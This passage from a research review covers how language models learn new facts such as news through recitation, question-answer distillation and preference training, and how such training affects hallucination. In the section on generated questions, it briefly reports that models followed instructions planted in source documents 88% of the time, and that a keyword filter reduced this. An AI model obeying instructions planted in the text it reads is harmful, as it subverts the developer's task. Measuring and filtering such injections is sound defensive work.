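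On Natural Questions, recitation raised the share of exactly correct answers from 10.2% to 14.2% for the model UL2 and from 31.5% to 35.8% for OpenAI's Codex. With the true passage in the prompt, UL2 reached 41.0% and Codex 49.3%. Recitation therefore produced about an eighth of the gain that the true passage did for UL2, and about a quarter for Codex.

Sun and colleagues got even these gains only by sampling 20 passages for each question and taking the most common answer. With this vote, UL2 was right 53.4% of the time on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, compared with 48.7% when it answered directly. But their breakdown of the individual attempts implies that a single sampled passage led to the right answer only 45.7% of the time, slightly less often than answering directly. Yu and Ji's model recites only once per answer, though it was trained specifically to do so.

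Sun and colleagues also trained Google's PaLM in a way that resembles associative distillation. The model learned to generate a Wikipedia heading from a question, and then the passage from the heading. This training, combined with answering from several passages at once, raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 28.7% to 32.2%. A heading might also help with news like the Bayern story, because the model could select the article by subject before generating the article's first sentence.

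Recitation helps less when a model already reasons before answering. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Sun's recitation method as a baseline for two models. They gave every method some retrieved facts, after removing any that contained the answer. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.8% with recitation and 28.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-8B, whose training included step-by-step reasoning, scored 35.3% with recitation and 33.8% with step-by-step reasoning. On TriviaQA, it did worse with recitation, scoring 58.5% against 60.1%.

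A model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it on the page. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not reliably recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. When models built for reasoning thought first, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

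For news, this means that recalling first can help only after training has stored the article in the weights. It also suggests why associative distillation might work. Calderon and colleagues give the model the surrounding text to test whether it has stored a fact, while Yu and Ji train the model to write that text itself. Giving Fact+Naïve the surrounding text from the CNN articles would show whether it had stored them but could not recall them.

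Some of the benefit may come from the length of the text rather than its content. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with no reasoning. They attribute this gain to the extra computation the model does while processing the filler. They also listed related facts from the model's own reasoning, removing any statements that gave away the answer. This list helped more than filler of similar length. In one case, listing the first nine kings of Nepal helped the model name the tenth.

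The filler result might explain part of the associative model's lead over Fact+Naïve, but probably not much. Unlike LLaMA-7B, Gemini had been trained extensively on reasoning, and Gekhman and colleagues note that early studies of models without such training found no benefit from filler.

### When the news contradicts what the model knew

*Memorization vs. Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025), a later study of a related method, includes the comparison missing from the CNN experiment. Li and Goyal built the Knowledge Update Playground, a collection of invented but realistic news about 1,000 real people, companies, landmarks and other subjects. For each subject, they used one invented change that contradicts something the model had learned, such as a carmaker dropping over-the-air software updates. GPT-4o wrote five articles about each change, and Li and Goyal mixed these with a much larger amount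 of real news about the same subjects.

Li and Goyal's method, memory-conditioned training, is based on the idea that a model may store both the old fact and the new one and produce whichever fits the surrounding text. Before training, the model writes an encyclopedia-style account of each subject from its prior knowledge. They then place a random piece of that account before each article about the subject and compute the loss only on the article, so the model is trained to produce the news right after its own account of what it knew before. At test time, the model first writes what it remembers about the subject, ideally including the news, and then answers.

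The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions with four options. In one test the wrong options are all invented and misleading, and in the other they include the old fact.

| Training | Model recalls first | Picks new fact over inventions | Picks new fact when old fact is an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles only | No | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Articles only | Yes | 41.5% | 17.3% |
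| Memory-conditioned | No | 30.1% | 7.6% |
| Memory-conditioned | Yes | 60.7% | 45.1% |
| None, with retrieved passages in the prompt | No | 93.0% | 82.2% |

Recalling first doubled the score against inventions even after ordinary training. The special training added less when the model answered directly, but combining it with recall did much better than either alone. If associative distillation behaves the same way, part of its gain comes from writing before answering, which could also help a model trained on plain articles. The pattern is less consistent for Mistral-7B, the other model in the study. When it recalled first on the test that includes the old fact, it scored 34.5% with memory-conditioned training and 40.4% after training on articles that GPT-4o had reworded in several styles.

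The models still often gave old facts after training. Even in its best result, Llama picked the old fact about as often as the new one. Li and Goyal also wrote 60 questions that depend on an update without mentioning it. One is about which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, where the articles reported that the Edinburgh science festival has given up private sponsors. With memory-conditioned training, the answers reflected the update 0.8% of the time for Llama and 1.8% for Mistral, and the old fact about 80% of the time. Recalling the article first did almost nothing to prevent these outdated answers, which are a different error from hallucinated details. With the right articles in the prompt, 69.6% of answers reflected the update.

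### When the recalled text is wrong

Associative distillation always trains on genuine articles, so the training data has no examples where the model's answer should contradict what it has just written. If the model later writes that a lorry struck the Velmouth bridge, this training makes it more likely to blame the lorry in its answer.

Sun and colleagues warn that their own method has this problem. When the model recites wrong facts, the answering step can't detect them and tends to give a wrong answer. Their TriviaQA figures suggest how much the answer depends on the passage. UL2 answered correctly 81% of the time when its passage contained the correct answer and 21% of the time when it didn't. For OPT-30B, the rates were 75% and 21%. These numbers exaggerate the effect of a bad passage, because a model that knows little about a subject is more likely to both recite and answer badly. A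 passage can also lack the answer without containing anything false.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct recollection either. Li and Goyal read 100 recollections that had led to correct multiple-choice answers. A quarter only copied or reworded the options. Where the model had recalled something more, the articles supported only 58% of the concrete details, and only 35% of the recollections contained no invented details. In one, the model correctly picked the suspension of the rugby coach Jamie Joseph but got the opponent and the year of the tournament wrong. These errors didn't affect the answer because the question didn't depend on them, but they would have appeared in the answer to an open question about the match. Since Li and Goyal checked only correct answers, we can't tell from their sample how often false recollections lead to wrong answers.

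Gekhman and colleagues tested both kinds of answer on a much larger scale. They had Gemini-2.5-Flash attempt each question 100 times and used a model with web search to check the facts in its reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of attempts with only correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, a set of simpler questions built from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

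Hard questions could again cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the accuracy of attempts with false facts against the accuracy of attempts without them and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.86 on the other. A slope of 1 would mean no difference, so they concluded that false facts reduce accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some accuracies are based on as few as ten attempts, and random error in the accuracy of attempts without false facts lowers the slope even if false facts do no harm.

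Their simulation of choosing among attempts better shows the size of the effect. Keeping only attempts that stated some facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and requiring those facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. Correctness therefore added a little over one point on each benchmark, far less than the raw gaps of 15 and 39 points. Incorrect facts may do more harm in associative distillation, because a recalled news article should contain the answer itself and the model can copy a mistake directly, whereas the facts in Gemini's reasoning are often only related to the answer.

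Rewarding correct answers won't necessarily make the recalled text more accurate. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B with a reward that depended on its final answer and format, but not on its reasoning. Its score on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, but its reasoning did not look consistently better, and often the model just reached the right answer sooner. The account of Jamie Joseph's suspension would receive the full reward under such a scheme. A developer training on news could do better by having a program check each recalled passage against the source article, which is available during training.

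## Question-answer training on new facts in other models

Yu and Ji tested naïve distillation only on LLaMA-7B. In experiments on other models, several learned to repeat their training answers almost perfectly but made mistakes when asked a reworded question or asked to combine two facts.

### A software library the model had not seen

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,260 question-answer pairs about Lamini, a software library for building language models. Llama-2-7B-chat is the direct successor of LLaMA-7B and the same size, so the study extends the evidence to a new subject more than to a new kind of model.

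GPT-4 graded the trained model's answers to test questions. It marked 43.88% as correct, 37.75% as correct with extra details and 18.36% as wrong, so about 80% were correct in some form. These percentages are consistent with 98 graded answers, although the test set has 140 questions. The test questions also closely resembled the training questions, so a model could score well by remembering the training pairs.

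Porwal and colleagues found extra details in nearly 40% of answers and attribute them to the model's original training. This category covers relevant information that the reference answer didn't need, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model invents details. In the printed example, the model adds only that fine-tuning can take a lot of computing power, which is true. They also don't report how often the model added such details before fine-tuning.

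Another answer does appear to contain a hallucinated detail. The question was whether Lamini, which mainly handles text, can also process audio and video. According to the reference answer, Lamini isn't designed to process video directly and might need additional tools. The trained model replied that Lamini can, and that its engine can learn from text, audio and video.

The study also reports 0% recall for functions with uncommon names, but this figure is based on only three functions. Porwal and colleagues picked 39 Lamini functions and separated those whose names reveal their purpose, such as "add_data", from the rest. The trained model correctly described 20 of the 23 functions with revealing names, but only 3 of the other 16. For the functions it had described correctly, they then gave it the descriptions and asked for the names. It named 9 of the 20 functions with revealing names and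 none of the other 3.

The drop from 20 of 23 to 3 of 16 is better evidence than the 0%. It suggests that the model often used prior knowledge to work out a description from the function's name instead of recalling the training pairs. A further test supports this. The model had to pick each of the nine remaining names from a list with four similar ones, and it got one right, while random guessing would get about two.

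### Commercial models and recent news

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested larger models through the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold at the time. For the news part, GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Associated Press articles published in September 2024. Wu and colleagues removed questions GPT-4o could already answer and trained each model on 50 of the remaining pairs, without the articles, for up to 30 passes. The table shows the best accuracy each OpenAI model reached.

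| Model | Trained question | Reworded question | Same question with a future date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 6% |

One training question asked for the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024. GPT-4o learned to repeat the correct answer, 103 degrees Fahrenheit, but answered 93 degrees when the question was reworded. The model had therefore stored the number but failed to retrieve it under the new wording.

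The reworded test also used different general instructions and dropped the labels that marked the question and answer in training. These changes, as well as the new wording, may explain the fall from 100% to 56%. GPT-4o mini scored 98%, so a model can learn news from question-answer pairs well enough to handle both the new wording and the other changes.

In the last column, the models should have declined to answer because the date had not yet arrived. They usually guessed instead, and GPT-4o again gave 103 degrees. Every training pair supplied an answer, and the instructions required a short phrase, so nothing in this training encouraged the models to decline.

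Google's Gemini 1.5 models correctly answered at most 6% of the news questions they were trained on. The training service's default settings were probably the cause, because the same model family later learned facts from question-answer pairs. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) reached accuracy above 90% in some conditions with this kind of training.

### When question-answer pairs work, and when they don't

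Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 Gemini models on different kinds of facts in different formats. Question-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except multi-step reasoning. They beat encyclopedia-style articles even when the test was to fill in a blank in such an article. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024 answered 11% of questions about them.

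In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues also found an advantage for this kind of training. Models retained 48% of new facts after exercises such as question answering and filling in blanks, compared with 17% after translation exercises with the same content.

These results suggest that training can succeed without the article. But Zhao and colleagues used about 10,000 characters of training data for every fact and tested the model on those same facts, whereas Yu and Ji used only a few pairs per article, which may not have covered every test question. Accuracy in the Gemini experiments also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion.

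Numbers were the hardest facts to learn. In one example, a campaign had received donations from 578 people, but the trained model answered 912. The wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude but were often far from the true value. A model can apparently learn what a plausible answer looks like without learning the answer, so a reader can't easily spot the error.

In *News Reporter*, Jain, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Phi-3-mini on 43,676 English question-answer pairs from television news transcripts, without including the transcripts themselves. Its score for answer correctness rose from 0.37 to 0.49 on questions from a month excluded from training. Some of that gain probably came from learning how to answer news questions, since the training pairs could hardly teach the details of later stories. Jain and colleagues did not count invented details.

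In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) tried to cover every sentence of a set of documents by having Qwen3-4B write question-answer pairs for each one. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and then on broader questions about the documents. On documents about subjects new to the model, it correctly answered 27.57% of single-fact questions, compared with 11.43% before training and 76.54% with the document in its prompt. The model was given only one sentence at a time when writing the pairs, so a sentence beginning with "she" could easily produce a question that didn't identify the person. Even so, the low score suggests that training on questions about a fact doesn't guarantee that the model learns it.

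Hou and colleagues also measured how often prior knowledge returns after training. They had the model write about a subject from its prior knowledge, changed the facts in that text, trained the model on the changed version and sampled five answers to each question. The old fact appeared in at least one of the five answers for 89.92% of questions before training and 39.63% afterwards. This supports Yu and Ji's view that prior knowledge competes with new material, though many of these errors are outdated answers rather than invented details.

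Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, lowered the second figure to 24.05% and raised single-fact accuracy on the new subjects to 52.49%. It also led the model to recall relevant facts before answering, much as associative distillation does. This recall may account for part of the gain.

Wrong answers can come from the new training data as well as from old knowledge. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on up to 3,000 facts it didn't know. The model learned almost all of them, but when some answers were much more common than others in the training data, it tended to give those answers to other questions too. It also became more confident and rarely declined to answer. A model trained on many stories about one politician might name that politician when asked about an unrelated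 story.

A model can also store facts and fail to combine them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained six Qwen and Llama models on biomedical and academic facts. One training pair stated that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos, and another that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. A test question then asked which drug targets genes expressed in embryos. Across the six models and two subjects, accuracy was 97–100% on the trained facts but 5–18% on questions that required combining them.

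Dai and colleagues then copied the model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer of the network to another. This added no information, but with the best choice of layers it raised accuracy on chained questions to 18–54%. These figures are an upper limit, because they chose the layers by checking which ones produced the right answer. The improvement still shows that some failures happen because the model doesn't use facts it has stored.

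### What the generated questions leave out

All of these methods require choosing what to ask about, and a language model usually makes that choice. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) examined those choices. They gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B short passages from a document and prompted them to write five kinds of task, including factual questions and requests for summaries. They also identified the text that each question relied on.

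The 65,000 questions and requests generated from a collection of patient records left 14–25% of the text unused, although the collection has only about 114,000 tokens, less than two per question. Coverage grew quickly at first, then slowed as later questions returned to the same passages. Many passages had five or more questions of the same kind, while others had none. Some unused text may contain no fact worth asking about, so these percentages don't measure the share of facts missed.

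Varying the prompts helped less than one might expect, because different kinds of prompt often produced questions about the same passages. Alimaskina and colleagues also found that presentation affected which passages the questions covered. When they put a banner above a paragraph calling it the most important passage, the share of questions about that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%.

Leftover web-page code had a larger effect. The researchers inserted copies of a meaningless block of code and numbers into the documents and tested six question-writing models. On average, 53–85% of the questions were about the inserted block, depending on the collection. Assigning each question to a single sentence cut this to 17–53%, but made it easier to miss facts that span several sentences. A developer who collects news from websites would face the same problem with badly cleaned pages.

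Between 0.6% and 13.3% of questions had no support in the text, depending on the model and collection. Tables were especially difficult for open-ended prompts. On a table with 600 cells, 99.5% of factual questions had support, compared with fewer than 10% of questions from a prompt for creative discussion. Answers can also go wrong when a document contains an instruction, such as an order to reply with a fixed phrase. The answering models followed such instructions 88% of the time on average, and a simple keyword filter reduced this to 13%.

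Developers can spread questions more evenly. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) describes sampling passages in proportion to document length, which balances coverage between documents but doesn't control which sentence a question is about. In *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 on recent sports events. They found that generating more training text could improve accuracy but might cover the facts unevenly. They got more even coverage by generating examples fact by fact.

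No one appears to have tested directly whether a trained model invents most about details that no training question covered. Alimaskina and colleagues did not train a student model on their questions, and Mecklenburg and colleagues studied accuracy rather than invention. The pattern may also be less simple, because many questions about one part of a story might teach a model to answer confidently about the whole story. The worst inventions could then concern details that the questions missed in otherwise well-covered articles.

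### Finding the cause of a wrong detail

Suppose a model trained on question-answer pairs about the Velmouth bridge answers that the bridge closed because a lorry struck it, but according to the source article, the cause was a crack in the main bearing. A tester who has the training pairs can distinguish three causes of the model's error.

| Cause | What the training pairs contain | What to change |
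|---|---|---|
| The training answer was wrong | A pair that blames a lorry | Check answers against the article |
| The pairs never covered the detail | No pair that gives the cause | Add a question about the cause |
| The model did not learn the detail | A pair that correctly gives the crack | Add varied wordings or change the training method |

Coverage has to be judged detail by detail. A training answer that Officer Wilt "had surgery" covers the surgery but not the body part operated on. A model trained on it could add the wrong body part, even though the training data includes a question-answer pair about his condition.

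If a correct pair exists, the tester should ask the training question word for word and then in several new wordings. A model that fails the original question hasn't learned the answer reliably. One that passes it but fails the others has the same problem as GPT-4o with the Dodger Stadium temperature. *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (2025) introduces a benchmark with separate questions for direct recall, paraphrases and multi-step use, which can help with this step. The tester still has to inspect the pairs to find bad or missing training answers.

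The tester should also ask the original model, before fine-tuning, each question several times. If it also gives a lorry as the cause, the detail probably comes from its earlier training. If only the fine-tuned model does, the tester can search the other training pairs for mentions of a lorry.

To test whether leaving facts out of the training questions causes a model to invent details, a researcher could write a checked question-answer pair for every fact in a set of articles and randomly leave half of the pairs out of training. The researcher would ask the model about every fact before and after training, and count the unsupported details in its answers for each half. Random selection matters because question writers tend to skip less prominent facts, which may be harder to learn anyway.

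## Learning from a teacher that can look things up

Yu and Ji gave the article to the teacher but not to the student. The same gap appears whenever a model learns to imitate a demonstrator who knows more than it does. Leo Gao wrote in 2021, two years before the CNN experiment, that such a model would likely guess the information it lacks and answer as if it had seen it.

### Copying answers without the knowledge behind them

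In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Gao considers a model that imitates a human demonstrator who has information that the model lacks. The model can't work out which answer the demonstrator will give, so the best it can do is match how often each answer occurs. With $h$ for the missing information, $i$ for the question and $r$ for the answer, it should learn the probabilities

$$P(r \mid i) = \sum_h P(r \mid i, h)\,P(h \mid i).$$

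Sampling an answer from this sum amounts to guessing $h$ and then answering as the demonstrator would after seeing it. A demonstrator who has the information states it without hedging, so the model states its guess without hedging too. Gao adds that nothing in the output shows that the model guessed.

For the Velmouth bridge, $h$ is the article. A student that has no information about Velmouth can only base its answer on the kinds of report that would fit the question, in which the cause could be a crack, a ship or a flood. If it answers that a ship was the cause, its wording is as plain as the teacher's statement that inspectors found a crack.

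John Schulman, the lead developer of ChatGPT, made this argument in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, available from Berkeley News as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers from it. If the graph already contains the genre of Star Wars, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to output a stored fact. But training on the answer "Solo" when the graph has nothing about the spin-off film about Han Solo teaches the model to answer without the relevant fact. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because they store fewer facts than ChatGPT.

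*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that makes the incentive easy to calculate. The training question is "When was John Estes born?", the answer is 1987, and the student has never read about Estes. Suppose the student starts with half its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over 100 possible years.

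| What the student does | Probability of "1987" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I don't know" half the time, otherwise guesses a year | 0.5% | 5.3 |
| Always guesses a year | 1% | 4.6 |
| Has memorised the year | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 |

Moving from the first row to the second lowers the loss, although the student has learned nothing about Estes. It also helps with the birth year of every other person in the training set whom the student doesn't know, while memorising 1987 helps with only one question. We therefore expect the student to learn to guess early and to learn the individual years more slowly, if at all.

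Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, regards memorising such an answer as harmless but not very useful, since the developer wants a general skill of answering questions. With news, though, memorising the answer is the goal. The argument therefore shows that question-answer training on news rewards guessing until the model learns the facts, but not that such training has to fail.

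Readers of Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, so it can add to the stored facts that Schulman's picture treats as fixed. GPT-4o's results support this, since it learned all the news answers it was trained on, but it also guessed about events that had not yet happened. A model can therefore memorise its training answers and still guess when it should decline to answer.

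The other objection was that a figure in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper shows fine-tuned models hallucinating less than the original model. That figure covers tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come from a text in the prompt. Goldberg limits the argument to questions a model has to answer from its own knowledge.

### Counting supported statements

To test the argument, researchers need to count invented statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a way to do this for biographies. An annotator or a program breaks a biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against Wikipedia. For a response $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$, the score is

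$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that Wikipedia supports}}{|A_y|}.$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Human annotators scored model-written biographies of 183 people and gave ChatGPT 58.3%. Its score was about 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI, which searched the web before writing, got 71.5%. Min and colleagues built an automatic version whose estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores.

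FActScore measures only precision, so a biography with three safe statements can score higher than one with thirty supported statements and five unsupported ones. The numbers of supported and unsupported statements are therefore useful alongside the percentage.

### A better-informed teacher and a slightly worse student

A pilot study in *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of the argument. The teacher and student were both Llama-2 7B without instruction training, so they had the same prior knowledge. Lin and colleagues chose 500 people as biography subjects for training and tested on the 183 from Min and colleagues. Five of the 500 served as examples in the teacher's prompt. The teacher wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495, first with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt and then without any, which made 4,950 training examples each time. The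 student trained on the request and the biography without the passages, as in naïve distillation.

The table shows the results on the 183 test people, with the average number of statements per biography.

| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher without retrieval | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Teacher with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Student fine-tuned on biographies written without retrieval | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
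| Student fine-tuned on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training, better over worse biographies, all without retrieval | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference training, retrieved over unretrieved biographies | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Retrieval raised the teacher's score by 16.3 points and lowered its student's by 2.2. Gao and Schulman would predict a drop for the student, but this one is small. Lin and colleagues report no margin of error, and scores vary so much between famous and obscure people that a two-point gap over 183 biographies could be due to chance.

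If the gap is real, it looks more like the result of guessing than of factual forgetting. The student of the better-informed teacher made about as many supported statements per biography as the other student, but about two more unsupported ones. Forgetting should have reduced the number of correct statements too.

Lin and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Training the model to prefer biographies written with retrieval over those written without it lowered its FActScore to 23.5. When they took both biographies from the model without retrieval and preferred the one with the higher FActScore, the score rose to 41.6. The 18.1-point gap between these results is about eight times the gap between the two fine-tuned students.

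One likely reason is that the pairs isolate what retrieval adds. Much of what the student learns from an ordinary training biography is form and wording, but a retrieved and an unretrieved biography differ largely in specific facts, many of which the student can't know. Copying the teacher can't be the whole explanation, however, because the student in the last row made about 48 statements per biography, while the teachers made about 35. The two kinds of preference training also differed in where the preferred biographies came from and how Lin and colleagues chose them, so retrieval may not account for the entire gap.

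This result may differ from Yamamoto and Kawahara's because the two studies tested different knowledge. Yamamoto and Kawahara's model improved when they trained it to prefer the reference answers to its own, but they asked it about news in the training set. Lin and colleagues asked about people who were not in theirs. Preference training could well teach a model the stories it covers while making the model guess more about everything else. A developer who tests only on the trained stories would miss the extra guessing.

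Lin and colleagues then tried a remedy when training Llama-2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. For the 1,013 instructions that called for facts, they replaced the human answers with the model's own. This raised the biography score from 44.7 to 49.5. Unsupported statements per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, and supported ones fell from 21.1 to 19.9. On a set of 141 other knowledge questions, the score hardly changed, going from 54.4 to 54.2.

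Before fine-tuning, with only five example biographies in its prompt, the model scored 53.1, higher than either fine-tuned version. But it also wrote less, with 15.3 supported statements per biography. Some of the fall in accuracy after fine-tuning therefore comes from longer answers, which include more claims beyond the model's knowledge.

### The answers attached to unfamiliar questions

In Lin and colleagues' pilot, both students were trained to write full biographies, so neither had a reason to hold back. Katie Kang and colleagues, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what happens when the training answers to unfamiliar questions change. Their hypothesis is that a model can't find the right answer to each of these questions, so it learns a single "blind guess" that does best on all of them together:

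$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x,\,s) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s).$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, each with a question $x$ and a target answer $s$, and $L$ is the loss. $P$ does not depend on $x$, so the model gives the same distribution of answers for every question. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would default to this distribution whenever a test question was unfamiliar.

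The first test of the idea used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if Llama-2 7B, given a few examples, assigned the correct letter a probability below about 70%. Half of the training questions were unfamiliar. In one version of the training set, the answers to these were spread evenly over the four letters, and in another they were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the answers of the model trained on the first version moved towards an even spread, and those of the other model moved towards half B and half C, whatever the correct letter was. The preference for B and C must come from the training answers, because prior knowledge of the questions' subjects can't produce it.

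Kang and colleagues ran the "I don't know" experiment on TriviaQA. They had the original model answer each question 12 times and classed the question as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. When the training answer to every unfamiliar question was "I don't know", the model learned to decline such questions, whereas after training on the correct answers it guessed. They also made "I don't know" the training answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions, and the model then gave that answer about as often to familiar questions as to unfamiliar ones.

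The random version is a control showing that adding refusals to the training set isn't enough to teach a model when to refuse. The refusals have to be paired with questions that the model can recognise as unfamiliar.

The rewards in reinforcement learning can have the same effect as relabelling. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also got −3, the model guessed, since a wrong answer scored no worse. When "I don't know" got 0, the model increasingly declined unfamiliar questions. With these scores, an answer that is correct with probability $p$ earns $5p - 3$ on average, so the model should answer only if $p$ is above 60%.

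Long answers are harder to relabel, because someone has to remove only the unfamiliar details. Kang and colleagues instead trained a reward model, which predicts a score for each answer, and used it to train Llama-2 7B on biographies and summaries of films and books. The results depended on whose answers the reward model had learned from.

| Training | True statements, biographies | True statements, plots |
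|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Rewards learned from GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Rewards learned from Llama-2's own answers | 64% | 80% |

When GPT-3.5 writes the training answers, many statements that are unfamiliar to Llama-2 are true and earn high scores. A reward model built on Llama-2 therefore learns to score unfamiliar statements highly even when they are false. Lin and colleagues' student models may have gone wrong in a similar way. When Llama-2 wrote the answers instead, most of the unfamiliar statements were false, and the reward model learned to give them low scores. The language model trained on these rewards made far fewer false statements than after ordinary fine-tuning, and at least as many true ones.

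One summary was of the puppet show *Sam and Friends*. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model described Sam as a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. When trained with rewards learned from Llama-2's own answers, it wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and much closer to the truth.

### Training only on what the model can recall

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of limiting training answers to what a model already knows, an approach they call knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. They used 3,468 Open Assistant examples and Qwen 3 4B as the main model.

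Their two new methods differ in how they decide what to keep. Evidence Rewrite has the original model write its own answer, checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps the supported ones. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and keeps the claims the original model can recall. For each factual claim, GPT-5-mini writes five questions and the original model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that confirms it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. In both methods, another model then rewrites the answer from the remaining claims, or writes a refusal if too little is left.

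This test of recall is lenient, since two confirming answers out of ten can be enough to pass. About a fifth of the factual claims in the human answers still failed it.

The table shows results for biographies of 500 people. The numbers of unsupported claims are approximate, calculated from the percentages Becker and colleagues report. "Confidence filter" is UNIT-cut, an earlier method that removes claims the model assigns a low probability.

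| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 34.1 |
| Model's own answers, as in FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 33.4 |
| Confidence filter | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 76.4 |

The score jumped to 76.4 partly because Becker and colleagues give a refusal the full score, whereas Min and colleagues leave refusals out. Without refusals, the average for Recall Rewrite would be about 52, still well above the 34 for human answers. Some of that gain comes from refusing to answer questions about the most difficult people. The counts of claims are easier to interpret. Unsupported claims fell by more than three quarters, and supported claims fell by half.

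The tradeoff was better on WildHalu, a set of 500 more varied subjects, where supported claims fell by about a quarter and unsupported ones by about half. The confidence filter may suit a developer who can't accept losing that many supported claims, since it removed a third of the unsupported claims in biographies and almost none of the supported ones.

Lin and colleagues' remedy did not help here. Qwen 3 4B is much smaller than Llama-2 70B, and its own answers presumably contain more mistakes for the student to copy. Evidence Rewrite, which removes many of these mistakes, did better.

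Becker and colleagues also tested directly whether unknown facts in the training answers cause the problem. They trained Qwen on three sets of answers, in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known to it. Each set had 1,777 ordinary answers and the same 302 refusals.

| Known claims in training | Refusals, biographies | Supported share of claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
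| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

With the same number of refusals in training, the model refused 214 times in one case and 4 times in another. Kang and colleagues' random control suggests why. When the ordinary answers contain only facts the model has already learned, the refusals mark the facts it hasn't. If the ordinary answers are also full of unfamiliar facts, that pattern disappears and the model learns to answer anyway. Raising the share of known claims from zero to half made almost no difference, so a partial clean-up of the training data may achieve little.

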